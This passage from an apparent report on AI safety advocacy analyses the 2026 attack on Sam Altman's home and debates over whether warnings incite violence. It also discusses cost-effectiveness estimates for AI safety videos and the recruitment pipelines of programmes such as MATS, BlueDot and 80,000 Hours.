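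Telling people what they can do should reduce ridicule that comes from helplessness, while evidence should reduce ridicule that comes from disbelief. The Hugging Face story persuaded the conservatives in Engagious's dial tests, so they had apparently been unconvinced rather than too frightened to listen.

It makes sense to reply to mockery only once, with a fact that bystanders can check. Calling the mocker a coward or a shill would repeat the treatment that made people feel worse in Shenk and Fruzzetti's laboratory.

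### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set part of an outside gate on fire. Prosecutors say it was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and that within an hour he was trying to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatening to kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

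*Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail* (Gold, 2026) reports that the suspect was carrying more incendiary material and a document that called for the killing of AI chief executives and their investors. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes a passage about "our impending extinction". In another passage, the writer reasoned that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example.

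He had spent time among AI safety advocates online. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and called AI development "a race to the grave". On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

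He was more direct elsewhere. The broadcaster KRDO reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in an online exchange with the hosts of the podcast *The Last Invention*. He also joined the forum of Stop AI, a protest group, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he was firmly told yes and never posted again (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

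PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", banned him and said that he had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

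Moreno-Gama faces two state counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard, along with attempted arson and two federal charges. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*. He pleaded not guilty in May. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that the FBI says he planned the attack, and that in June San Francisco police were looking for a young woman who they thought might have helped him. She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

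His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls it "a property crime, at best" and says he was suffering from acute psychosis. His parents said his mental health problems had begun recently and they had been trying to get him treatment. The court heard on 8 July that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward said the defence wasn't pursuing it for now. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gives 19 August as the date of the preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

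### Whether warnings lead to violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if a listener resorts to extreme measures after hearing prominent people such as Yudkowsky repeatedly predict that humanity will soon die out. She thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, explains how this might work. People who think the end is near tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules don't apply to them. Abrams finds such beliefs in the Islamic State, among white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and in Ted Kaczynski, who bombed people for nearly 20 years to stop modern technology. Another example is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see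 AI as a threat to humanity.

All of Abrams's examples are violent, so they can't show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. Jehovah's Witnesses also expect the present world to end, and they refuse to serve in armies. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone. The ABC poll found in October 2026 that a third of American adults, or nearly 90 million people, see a high risk of extinction from AI. Even if ten of them turned violent in a year, that would be one in nine million. Knowing that someone holds the belief therefore doesn't help identify dangerous people, but warnings could still make one of those few more likely to attack.

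Research on political violence partly supports the critics. Nathan Kalmoe (2014) randomly assigned Americans to read political messages with or without mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, but not among others. But he tested violent language, and a calm statement that AI could kill everyone contains no call to fight. A similar experiment with extinction warnings would be cheap, though it would need enough participants to examine aggressive people separately, since an average over everyone could hide an effect.

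Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or in pairs. About a third had a history of mental illness. In nearly two-thirds of cases, the person had told family or friends that they intended to do something violent. Most people with a mental illness never attack anyone, so a diagnosis predicts little. Talk of killing executives is a specific warning, and Moreno-Gama's remark about "Luigi-ing" seems to have been an example.

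Advocates mainly reply that a true warning doesn't become wrong because one listener reacts to it with violence. If AI might kill everyone, staying silent would leave billions of people in danger to protect a few executives from a much smaller threat. If the fear is baseless, the warnings do little good to outweigh the harm. So people who disagree about the risk will rarely settle the argument over rhetoric, which partly depends on it. Abrams doesn't ask for silence either, and considers it "absolutely necessary" for AI's leaders to be open about the risks.

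PauseAI adds that without peaceful movements, desperate people would still exist, but they would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, says that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This fits Witte's model, because organising offers frightened people a response they can carry out. But Moreno-Gama's case is poor evidence for the idea, because he found two such groups and, if the charges are true, attacked anyway. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, makes a similar argument about the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who he says turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machinery.

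Advocates can still choose their words with unstable listeners in mind. Saying that extinction is certain and only months away suggests that there is no time for elections or treaties. Calling named executives murderers gives such listeners a target. A speaker can avoid both and still make the main claim, that AI might kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time* shows how a demand for state action can be misread. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics have quoted the remark against him ever since, although he was describing how states might enforce an international agreement.

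Explaining why violence would fail also helps. Killing one chief executive would leave the company, its rivals and its computers in place, and it would make legislators less willing to meet anyone who shares the killer's fears. Someone who accepts that AI could end the world but hasn't considered these consequences may need to hear about them more than they need another condemnation of violence.

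### What groups do about violence

PauseAI US, which is separate from the global PauseAI, vets its volunteers and rejects all law-breaking. Its director, Holly Elmore, told Goldman that she had expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who wanted to use civil disobedience. In 2024 they went on to found Stop AI, which accepts breaking the law but forbids violence.

In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. He then disappeared, and OpenAI instructed its staff to shelter in place after callers told police he had threatened to murder people at its offices. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces a public statement by people who had been in contact with him until the night before. They had found his home unlocked and empty, and they notified security staff at the large AI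 companies, though they knew of no specific threat. They also addressed him: "We care about you. Please let us know you're okay." He was still missing the following April.

That response alerted the possible victims and gave a man in crisis a reason to come back, which a ban can't do. When Stop AI's moderators told Moreno-Gama that talk of violence would get him banned, they kept such talk off their forum, but he stopped posting and they lost contact with him. Under a better rule, a moderator would write privately to anyone who asks such a question, find out why, keep the messages, and call the police if the answer suggests a plan. Volunteers would need training to do this, and they would sometimes wrongly suspect harmless people.

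Moderators can't rely on wording alone. Any campaigner promoting a petition could have written "It's time to actually act", and PauseAI tells readers in its own guidance that "you need to be the one to do this". A campaigner can make such a sentence safer by naming the act, as in "It's time to act, so come to the meeting with your senator on Thursday." Otherwise, each reader has to decide what acting means.

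## What online video and paid creators achieve for the money

Advocates who give interviews leave the final cut to an editor. If they make their own videos, they control every sentence and can end with a request and a link, but they have to pay for production and find an audience.

Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Rational Animations has spent nearly $4.4 million on animated films. In 2025, 80,000 Hours started AI in Context, a channel of long, cinematic videos presented by a former actor, Aric Floyd. The first was about the scenario *AI 2027*, and the second was about the "MechaHitler" episode involving Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views for the first. 80,000 Hours (2025) published these figures at the end of the year (the last row follows from the others):

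| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Viewer minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The team roughly estimates that both videos took the same number of staff hours, yet the first produced 3.6 times as much viewing per dollar. Funders can't plan on a hit of that size. The topic probably helped, since a BBC video about *AI 2027* was also unusually popular. Some viewers might therefore have watched another video on the scenario if this one hadn't existed.

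### Fellowships, a film and a petition

Other projects train or pay creators. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* announces a paid, full-time, three-month programme for twenty people. MeteoWeb (2026), summarising a Washington Post report, describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that teaches influencers who usually cover romance novels, climate change or gadgets to talk about AI catastrophe. It also mentions sponsored posts and collaborations with science presenters such as Hank Green. A recommendation from a famous creator may have less effect than advocates hope. When Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice, 80,000 Hours saw no clear rise in views, though many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

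The Future of Life Institute chose conventional advertising for its $8 million American campaign, with 60-second films about childhood, work and regulation (Combs 2026, *'Protect what's human'*).

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026, after almost three years' work. According to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026), one producer sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and got six replies. The team eventually interviewed more than 40 people, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and the film includes their hopes as well as their fears. MeteoWeb says the film has had millions of views but gives no source. Center for Humane Technology's page *The AI Doc* offers viewers a discussion guide and invites them to join a campaign.

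On 3 October 2026 a group of YouTube creators launched Team Human, a petition for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, including Mark Rober (83.1 million) and the science channel Kurzgesagt (25.6 million). Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that these are subscriptions. Someone who follows five of the channels is therefore counted five times. A creator's signature also doesn't mean that their audience heard about the campaign. The Center for AI Safety, which supports Team Human, announced that several creators had published videos for the campaign, but the announcement doesn't give the number of signatures or a cost.

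The creators signed for different reasons. One cites the Hugging Face break-in, another the environment and a third misinformation. The variety may bring in people whom an extinction warning would put off, but a legislator who receives the signatures won't know which of these worries the signers share.

### Quality-adjusted viewer minutes

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare video projects the way charity evaluators compare malaria programmes. Both are involved with Manifund, which funds such videos. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, propose this unit:

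quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The last three terms are scores that the evaluator chooses:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and most channels should fall between 1 and 10. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
- Qf is fidelity, which combines how important the message is with how well it gets across. The standard is an average minute of Miles's videos. If you would swap two minutes of another video for one of his, that video scores 0.5.
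- Qm is alignment with the funder's aims, from −1 to 1. A funder who most wants people to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video about a pause 0.5.

Abramovitch and Chen divide the total by the project's cost. In that cost, they include unpaid work, valued at what the creator could have earned, and subtract income from advertisements and sponsors. They used creators' own viewing data where they could get it. For the rest, they generally took view counts and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watched 33% of each video.

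By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The best results came from two channels that earned their own income, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Short clips and long podcasts other than Cognitive Revolution did worse. Cognitive Revolution's $500,000 of revenue covered two-thirds of its estimated $750,000 cost, which tripled its score.

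Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a dollar buys about eight minutes of viewing through YouTube advertising, or ten if you pay people the world's average wage to watch. These minutes are not adjusted for quality, while the figure of 150 to 300 is. Mox's figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar is a fairer comparison, and it is still about 15 times what advertising buys. At eight minutes per dollar, the Future of Life Institute's $8 million would buy 64 million minutes, fewer than the 84 million that the *AI 2027* video got for $160,000.

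Advertisements reach people who would never look for a video about AI, which may suit a campaign aimed at voters. The averages come from channels that survived, and one commenter noted that anyone judging video as an investment also has to count the channels that failed.

### One film, nine answers

*Writing Doom* is a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, which won a $20,000 prize. In the discussion of the post, William Kiely estimated its value from its 507,000 views, supposing that the average viewer watched a third of it:

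507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer minutes

4,563,000 / $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer minutes per dollar

Kiely didn't know what share of the film people had watched, or whether the prize had covered Shepherd's costs and time. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, reports that viewers watch about 40% of his good 12-minute videos but 12% of his most popular podcasts. He thinks the film may have cost less than $10,000 in cash. If Shepherd also did half a year of unpaid work, valued at the $100,000 a year that Abramovitch assumed for other creators, the cost rises to $60,000. The table shows viewer minutes per dollar for each combination of watch share and cost.

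| Share watched | Cost $10,000 | Cost $20,000 | Cost $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 164 | 82 | 27 |
| One third | 456 | 228 | 76 |
| 40% | 548 | 274 | 91 |

The highest answer is 20 times the lowest, even before anyone applies a quality score. Shepherd could settle most of this uncertainty with her YouTube statistics and financial accounts, and she later sent Abramovitch her numbers. Those numbers can't settle the quality scores, because funders with different goals can correctly score the same film differently. Kiely expects the film to shift public opinion but not to create researchers, so a funder who wants voters might give it 1 for alignment, while one who wants researchers might give it 0.2.

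### The dispute over the scores

To judge audiences, Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people, mostly at Mox's San Francisco workspace and a social event, which AI safety creators they watched. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Abramovitch scored Miles's audience at 12 and Rational Animations' at 4. Trazzi objected that people remember Miles because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face. Sampling in such places also favours people whom AI safety videos have already won over. Abramovitch conceded the bias but thought 12 might even be too low. Another creator, Drew Spartz of AI Species, suggested using the prices advertisers pay as a more objective score. Those prices would reflect how much viewers are likely to spend, but they are a poor guide to who might write to a senator.

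Some of the plain numbers were also wrong. Abramovitch had credited Miles with 31.6 million viewer minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar. Miles replied that his own channel had 46.4 million minutes, that his appearances on another channel, Computerphile, had added roughly 97 million, and that he had received only about $300,000. His figures give 479 minutes per dollar. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work. That cost and Miles's viewing figures give 144 minutes per dollar. Neither calculation includes what Computerphile spent on the videos.

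Several readers thought the measure was biased against short clips. Michael Dickens recalculated the ranking by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok account, which had done badly on the original measure, came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 5 for Rational Animations. Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied that nobody acts on a video of under a minute, and that he would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. At five million, his preference implies that one hour-long viewing is worth at least 20 two-minute ones. The ratio would be 30 if value were proportional to minutes watched, and about six if it were proportional to the logarithm of minutes, as Dickens suggested.

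Chen said they were more confident in the rankings than in what a quality-adjusted minute is worth. But Dickens's version shows that the rankings depend on the formula too. The measure is most useful for comparing projects of the same kind, such as two animated explainers for the same audience, because the disputed scores largely cancel out.

### Whether viewers believe or act

One commenter compared measuring viewer minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out when the aim is to prevent malaria. Abramovitch largely agreed, saying that minutes are an imperfect proxy and that funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. He didn't think his post should cause large shifts in funding.

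80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website. The *AI 2027* video cost 11 cents per hour of viewing, so the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost between 33 cents and $33. The organisation considers even $33 good value compared with its other programmes.

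Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposes counting actions instead. His best example is a May 2025 video in which the channel Siliconversations urged viewers throughout to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40. At that rate, a video by Rational Animations and ControlAI with 1.4 million views would have produced 35,000 emails, but Trazzi believes, from talking to both groups, that it produced far fewer than 2,000. This comparison is some of the best evidence that a specific request matters more than reach, though he doesn't have the exact number for the larger video, and the smaller channel's viewers may have been more committed to begin with. The comparison also leaves out slower effects, since people may watch such videos for years before acting.

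Evidence about changes in belief is weaker. In a comment on the post, Otto Barten, who founded the Existential Risk Observatory, used the group's before-and-after surveys to estimate that an average of 22% of people who saw its media work lastingly changed their minds, or about 1.8 million people in total. The total is based mostly on newspaper circulation figures, which Barten admits may be too high. It also assumes that people who received a newspaper were as likely to change their minds as survey participants who had just read the article, so the true number is probably much smaller.

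Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, asks people at the start and end of his workshops how important the AI revolution is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to 40%. He has no control group, and someone can think AI is that important without thinking it dangerous.

Research on another documentary shows how to measure a film's effects better. Tristan Harris, who appears in *The AI Doc*, hopes it will be like *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change. Grant Jacobsen (2011) compared American postcodes near cinemas that showed Gore's film with postcodes farther away. Purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose by about 50% in the nearby areas over the next two months, but Jacobsen found little sign that the buyers bought again a year later. The same method could test whether *The AI Doc* led to more letters to Congress or donations.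 An advertiser could get stronger evidence by showing its films in a randomly chosen half of the country's television markets and then polling both halves.

### Sponsorship and trust

Team Human says that its creators weren't paid to sign the petition. It also acknowledges that the Center for AI Safety sponsors videos about AI safety, which creators have to label as sponsored. Signing and sponsorship are separate, but a viewer who has seen a creator's sponsored video may doubt that the creator signed without pay.

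Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) combined many experiments on commercial advertising and found that disclosing sponsorship made people rate the brand and the source somewhat less favourably. People also often miss the label. In an experiment by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016), fewer than one in ten recognised a labelled online article as advertising. These studies were about companies selling products, and people may judge a non-profit that warns of a danger more kindly, or more harshly if they already suspect a plot.

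Hiding the payment would be dishonest and risky. Opponents already search for the donors behind AI safety messages, as they did with the Tarbell Center's fellows, and a sponsorship that a critic uncovers looks worse than one the creator mentions in the first minute. The Center for AI Safety could measure how much trust a creator loses by disclosing the payment if it showed the same video to two randomly assigned groups, one with the sponsorship label and one without. It would tell the second group about the payment afterwards and ask both groups how much they trust the creator.

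## Recruiting people into AI safety work

80,000 Hours makes its videos partly to encourage career changes. Hardly any viewers will switch, but AI safety is a small enough field that a few hundred new people would matter. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research.

### From first contact to a job

Most people hear about AI safety from a friend, a video, a podcast or a student group long before they think of working on it. 80,000 Hours reaches many of them through its website, which had 6.6 million visits in 2024, and its newsletter, which had about 563,000 subscribers by the end of that year. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it also spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, then cut this spending because the advertisements weren't attracting enough promising people for the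 money.

People who want to know more can take an introductory course. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, it trained 3,500 people in 2024, and its total had passed 10,000 by 2026. It has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start projects. Student groups at universities such as Harvard and MIT run similar reading courses. These groups are hard to count because the students who run them soon graduate. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step such as an introductory course.

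People can also apply to 80,000 Hours for personal career advice. It received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, or one for every seven applications, compared with nearly one for every three in 2020. The head of its advising team writes in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that the team sets a higher bar for applicants who aren't mainly interested in AI.

The next step is usually a supervised project. The best-known programme is MATS, which pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about three months. MATS's *Summer 2026* announces its largest group so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, free housing and $24,000 of computing. Applicants wrote short answers and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed and wanted to do experimental research then took further tests, including three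 to five hours of coding. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, often after interviewing them. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, when it accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage. People who prefer policy can apply to GovAI, a research centre. In 2025, its programme alumni went on to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

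Finally, recruits need to find jobs. The 80,000 Hours job board drew about 960,000 clicks on vacancies in 2024, and the organisation knows of 142 people who found a position through it that year, or one for every 6,800 clicks. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times as high. Its *Half-year update* describes a later survey of 91 employers, which found about 181 more placements. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come from the board.

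80,000 Hours also looks for candidates on employers' behalf. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference. It said in August 2026 that roughly half the people hired for roles it had sought candidates for were never in its database.

### What surveys of recruits can show

Rethink Priorities surveys the effective altruism movement, from which AI safety has drawn many of its staff. In the 2024 survey, respondents named 80,000 Hours more often than anything else as important in getting them involved (59%). It ranked second, after personal connections, when they were asked what had most influenced their ability to do good (34%). Anyone who finds the survey can answer it, so it has no meaningful response rate. The results also concern joining effective altruism, which isn't the same as finding work in AI safety.

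Coefficient Giving ran a more selective survey in 2020, of 217 people whom it expected to do especially valuable work on humanity's long-term future. Their answers can help a funder see what successful recruits have in common, but not how many others had the same experiences and went elsewhere. For example, if an introductory talk attracts ten people and puts off ninety, a survey of only the ten will find that the talk mattered to all of them and miss its effect on the other ninety.

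About 2,040 users answered an 80,000 Hours survey about its effect on them, and half said it had increased the good they did through their careers. Of these respondents, 266 reported a better than 30% chance that 80,000 Hours had caused them to take a new job or degree course. Taken at face value, their answers imply that it caused an expected 80 to 266 such changes. Only 26 people said it had reduced the good they did, mostly through demoralisation or a job that suited them badly, but someone who came away demoralised is unlikely to fill in the organisation's questionnaire two years later. 80,000 Hours doesn't put much weight on these estimates, because it can't easily establish response rates or what people would have done otherwise.

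In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes completed a questionnaire, a response rate of 46%, and 56 of them (78%) were working on AI alignment or control. The share among all of the roughly 157 alumni could be anywhere from 36% (56/157), if none of the 85 who didn't answer worked in the field, to 90% (141/157), if all of them did. The true share is probably well above 36%, but it may be below 78%, because people with good news are more likely to report it.

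More recent figures from MATS are similar. It reported 80% in a notice for alumni who graduated before 2025, and its website now gives 75% for those who graduated before 2026. The figure may have dropped only because the newest alumni haven't had time to find a job. BlueDot Impact has advertised that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, though this depends on what counts as impactful.

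The organisers of BlueDot's 2022 alignment course offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. About two years later, they looked up every participant online and combined what they found with survey answers, a better method than a survey alone. Eighteen participants were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. By early 2024, 123 were working on it roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

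Of those 105 people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had not, and the organisers believe most of them would not have entered it without the course. The course cost about £150,000, or £1,430 for each of the 105 newcomers and £7,500 for each of the 20. The £7,500 figure could be too low, because some people who had never thought about AI safety would have become interested anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But the course may also have helped the 85 find work sooner or do it better.

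### From graduates to additional people

A recruitment figure can shrink quickly, as this example with invented numbers shows. A course has 1,000 graduates. A year later, 300 of them answer a survey, and 120 of those work in AI safety. That is 40% of respondents but 12% of all graduates.

| Step | People in the field |
|---|---|
| Assume that the 700 who didn't answer resemble the 300 who did | 400 |
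| Look everyone up, and find only 70 of the 700 in the field | 190 |
| Subtract the 40 who already worked in it before the course | 150 |
| Subtract those who would have entered anyway: 10% of the remaining 960, judging by similar people who didn't take the course | 54 |
| Subtract half of the 54, who took posts that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled | 27 |

If the course cost £500,000, the cost per person would be £1,250 at the top of the table and about £18,500 at the bottom. A real course could do better by also bringing people in sooner. If it led the 96 people who would have entered anyway to do so six months earlier, that would be a one-time gain of 48 years of work.

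The last two rows are the hardest to fill in. The best available way to estimate how many people would have entered anyway is to compare applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed. These two groups should be nearly alike in ability and ambition, so any difference in their later careers is mostly due to the programme. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) used this method on American postdoctoral fellowships in medical research. Scientists who received one published about one more paper over the next five years than similar scientists who didn't, an increase of about 20%.

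Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff would suit MATS well, because its mentors already rank applicants, but no AI safety programme seems to have published such a comparison. It would need several years of data. If 75% of 40 people just above the cutoff were in the field later, against 60% of 40 people just below it, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference would run from about −5 to 35 points, so MATS couldn't tell whether it had helped. Some people just below the cutoff will also reapply and get in, which MATS encourages. A researcher should keep them in the rejected group, because reapplying is one of the effects of being rejected. The 108 people BlueDot's organisers didn't offer a place in 2022 would make a rougher comparison group, and looking them up would take a few days.

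### Counting research years

Staff at 80,000 Hours once sorted career changes into groups worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how much more good the person would do and how likely the change would have been without help. Changes for the worse could score negative points.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) was a more detailed early attempt. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year. One such year is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant in a programme, the model calculates

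research years = researcher's weight × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × discount for delay × chance of still working in AI)

with the programme and without it. The difference is the benefit. In the simplest case, a $100,000 programme for 100 researchers gives each a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That produces 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 research years, or 600 per million dollars.

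The real estimates use many more assumptions. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. Research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so work done ten years from now counts for about a tenth as much as work done today. Research on "trojans", harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in an AI system, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness.

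| Programme | Cost | Research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize competition on detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying one scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event ranked first mainly because it cost about $15 per head. That implies roughly 350 guests, so the benefit estimated in the model works out to about five months of a scientist's work per guest. The Center for AI Safety counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as a guest. It is hard to believe that a party changes people's research that much, even allowing for the professors who attended.

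The result depends on guesses about very small changes in what people study. For the prize competition, the model assumes that participants' research had an average relevance of 5.05 beforehand, and that 2% of it then moved to trojans, which have a relevance of 10. This raises the average to about 5.15 (0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10), and most of the benefit comes from sustaining that small gain for years. The Center for AI Safety says that it made most of its assumptions "following a short moment of thought", and that reasonable disagreement about relevance could change the results more than a thousandfold. It recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. Until someone does this, the model is more useful for identifying what needs to be found out than for ranking programmes.

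### What persuades machine-learning researchers

The model assigns a high value to professors and scientists, but they rarely apply for beginners' courses, so advocates have tried talking to them directly. In 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had papers at two leading conferences. About three-quarters thought that people would eventually build very general AI. They were split on whether such a system might pursue goals its designers hadn't intended. Sceptics often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing. Of the 55 who answered a question about doing alignment research themselves, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those wanted to learn more or be given a specific research question.

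Gates contacted participants again some months later. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are self-reports to the person who had interviewed them, but they suggest that a long conversation with an expert can influence people more than a party can.

Later that year, Gates and Collin Burns paid 28 machine-learning researchers to read and rate introductions to AI safety. They tended to prefer pieces that other machine-learning researchers had written for their colleagues, such as Jacob Steinhardt's series "More Is Different for AI". They liked philosophical arguments and general journalism less. The sample was too small for the exact ranking to be reliable.

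Both studies are now dated. Gates interviewed researchers before ChatGPT came out, and some of them wanted to see the problem in existing systems before they took an interest. An advocate can now show them the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody seems to have repeated the reading test, but the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* covers some of the same ground as the interviews. Of its 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Many researchers may therefore be sympathetic without knowing the arguments, and a recruiter would do well to explain those arguments in technical terms.

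### Whether the field lacks applicants or posts

In November 2026, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez asked 80,000 Hours' audience to switch to AI safety work immediately, in *It's still up to us in 2027*. She said many good organisations couldn't grow fast enough because they couldn't find the right people, and that substantial funding was available for good projects.

That is hard to reconcile with a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found one explanation. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. They therefore hired people who needed little supervision, and they trusted the word of colleagues who had worked with a candidate more than degrees or publications. Some interviewees expected AI to make this worse, because beginners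 often accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice. In policy, the main shortage was of people who had worked in government.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, says programmes and jobs are so selective because there are too few founders, field-builders and grantmakers. The interviews are weaker evidence because MATS trains people for these employers and the interviewees recommended more of what fellowships offer. People willing to mentor fellows aren't scarce, since MATS accepted only 27% of those who applied to be mentors for winter 2026. But supervising a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years.

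Both sides can be right if the shortage is of experienced people. BlueDot alone has taught about nine times as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field, though some of its students studied biosecurity. 80,000 Hours found that employers were getting more weak applicants from its job board than in 2024. For a capable beginner, the last row of the invented example probably matters most. If three similar people want the same post, the field gains very little when one of them gets it. A professor who brings a research programme and can supervise five students creates posts instead of filling one. Anthropic evidently wants such people. Its residency, advertised in November 2026, pays professors, company founders and senior engineers at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year to move into this work, and doesn't require a background in machine learning.

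Beginners can make their ability easier to judge, even without fifteen years of experience. Rodriguez advises them to write and to build side projects, and says that 80,000 Hours hired a colleague after he built his own platform for matching people with AI safety jobs. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* is a similar project. Pranjal Garg wrote it after months of mostly unsuccessful applications, collecting the projects offered by four fellowships and analysing which research topics they prioritised.

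### Whether recruits speed up AI development

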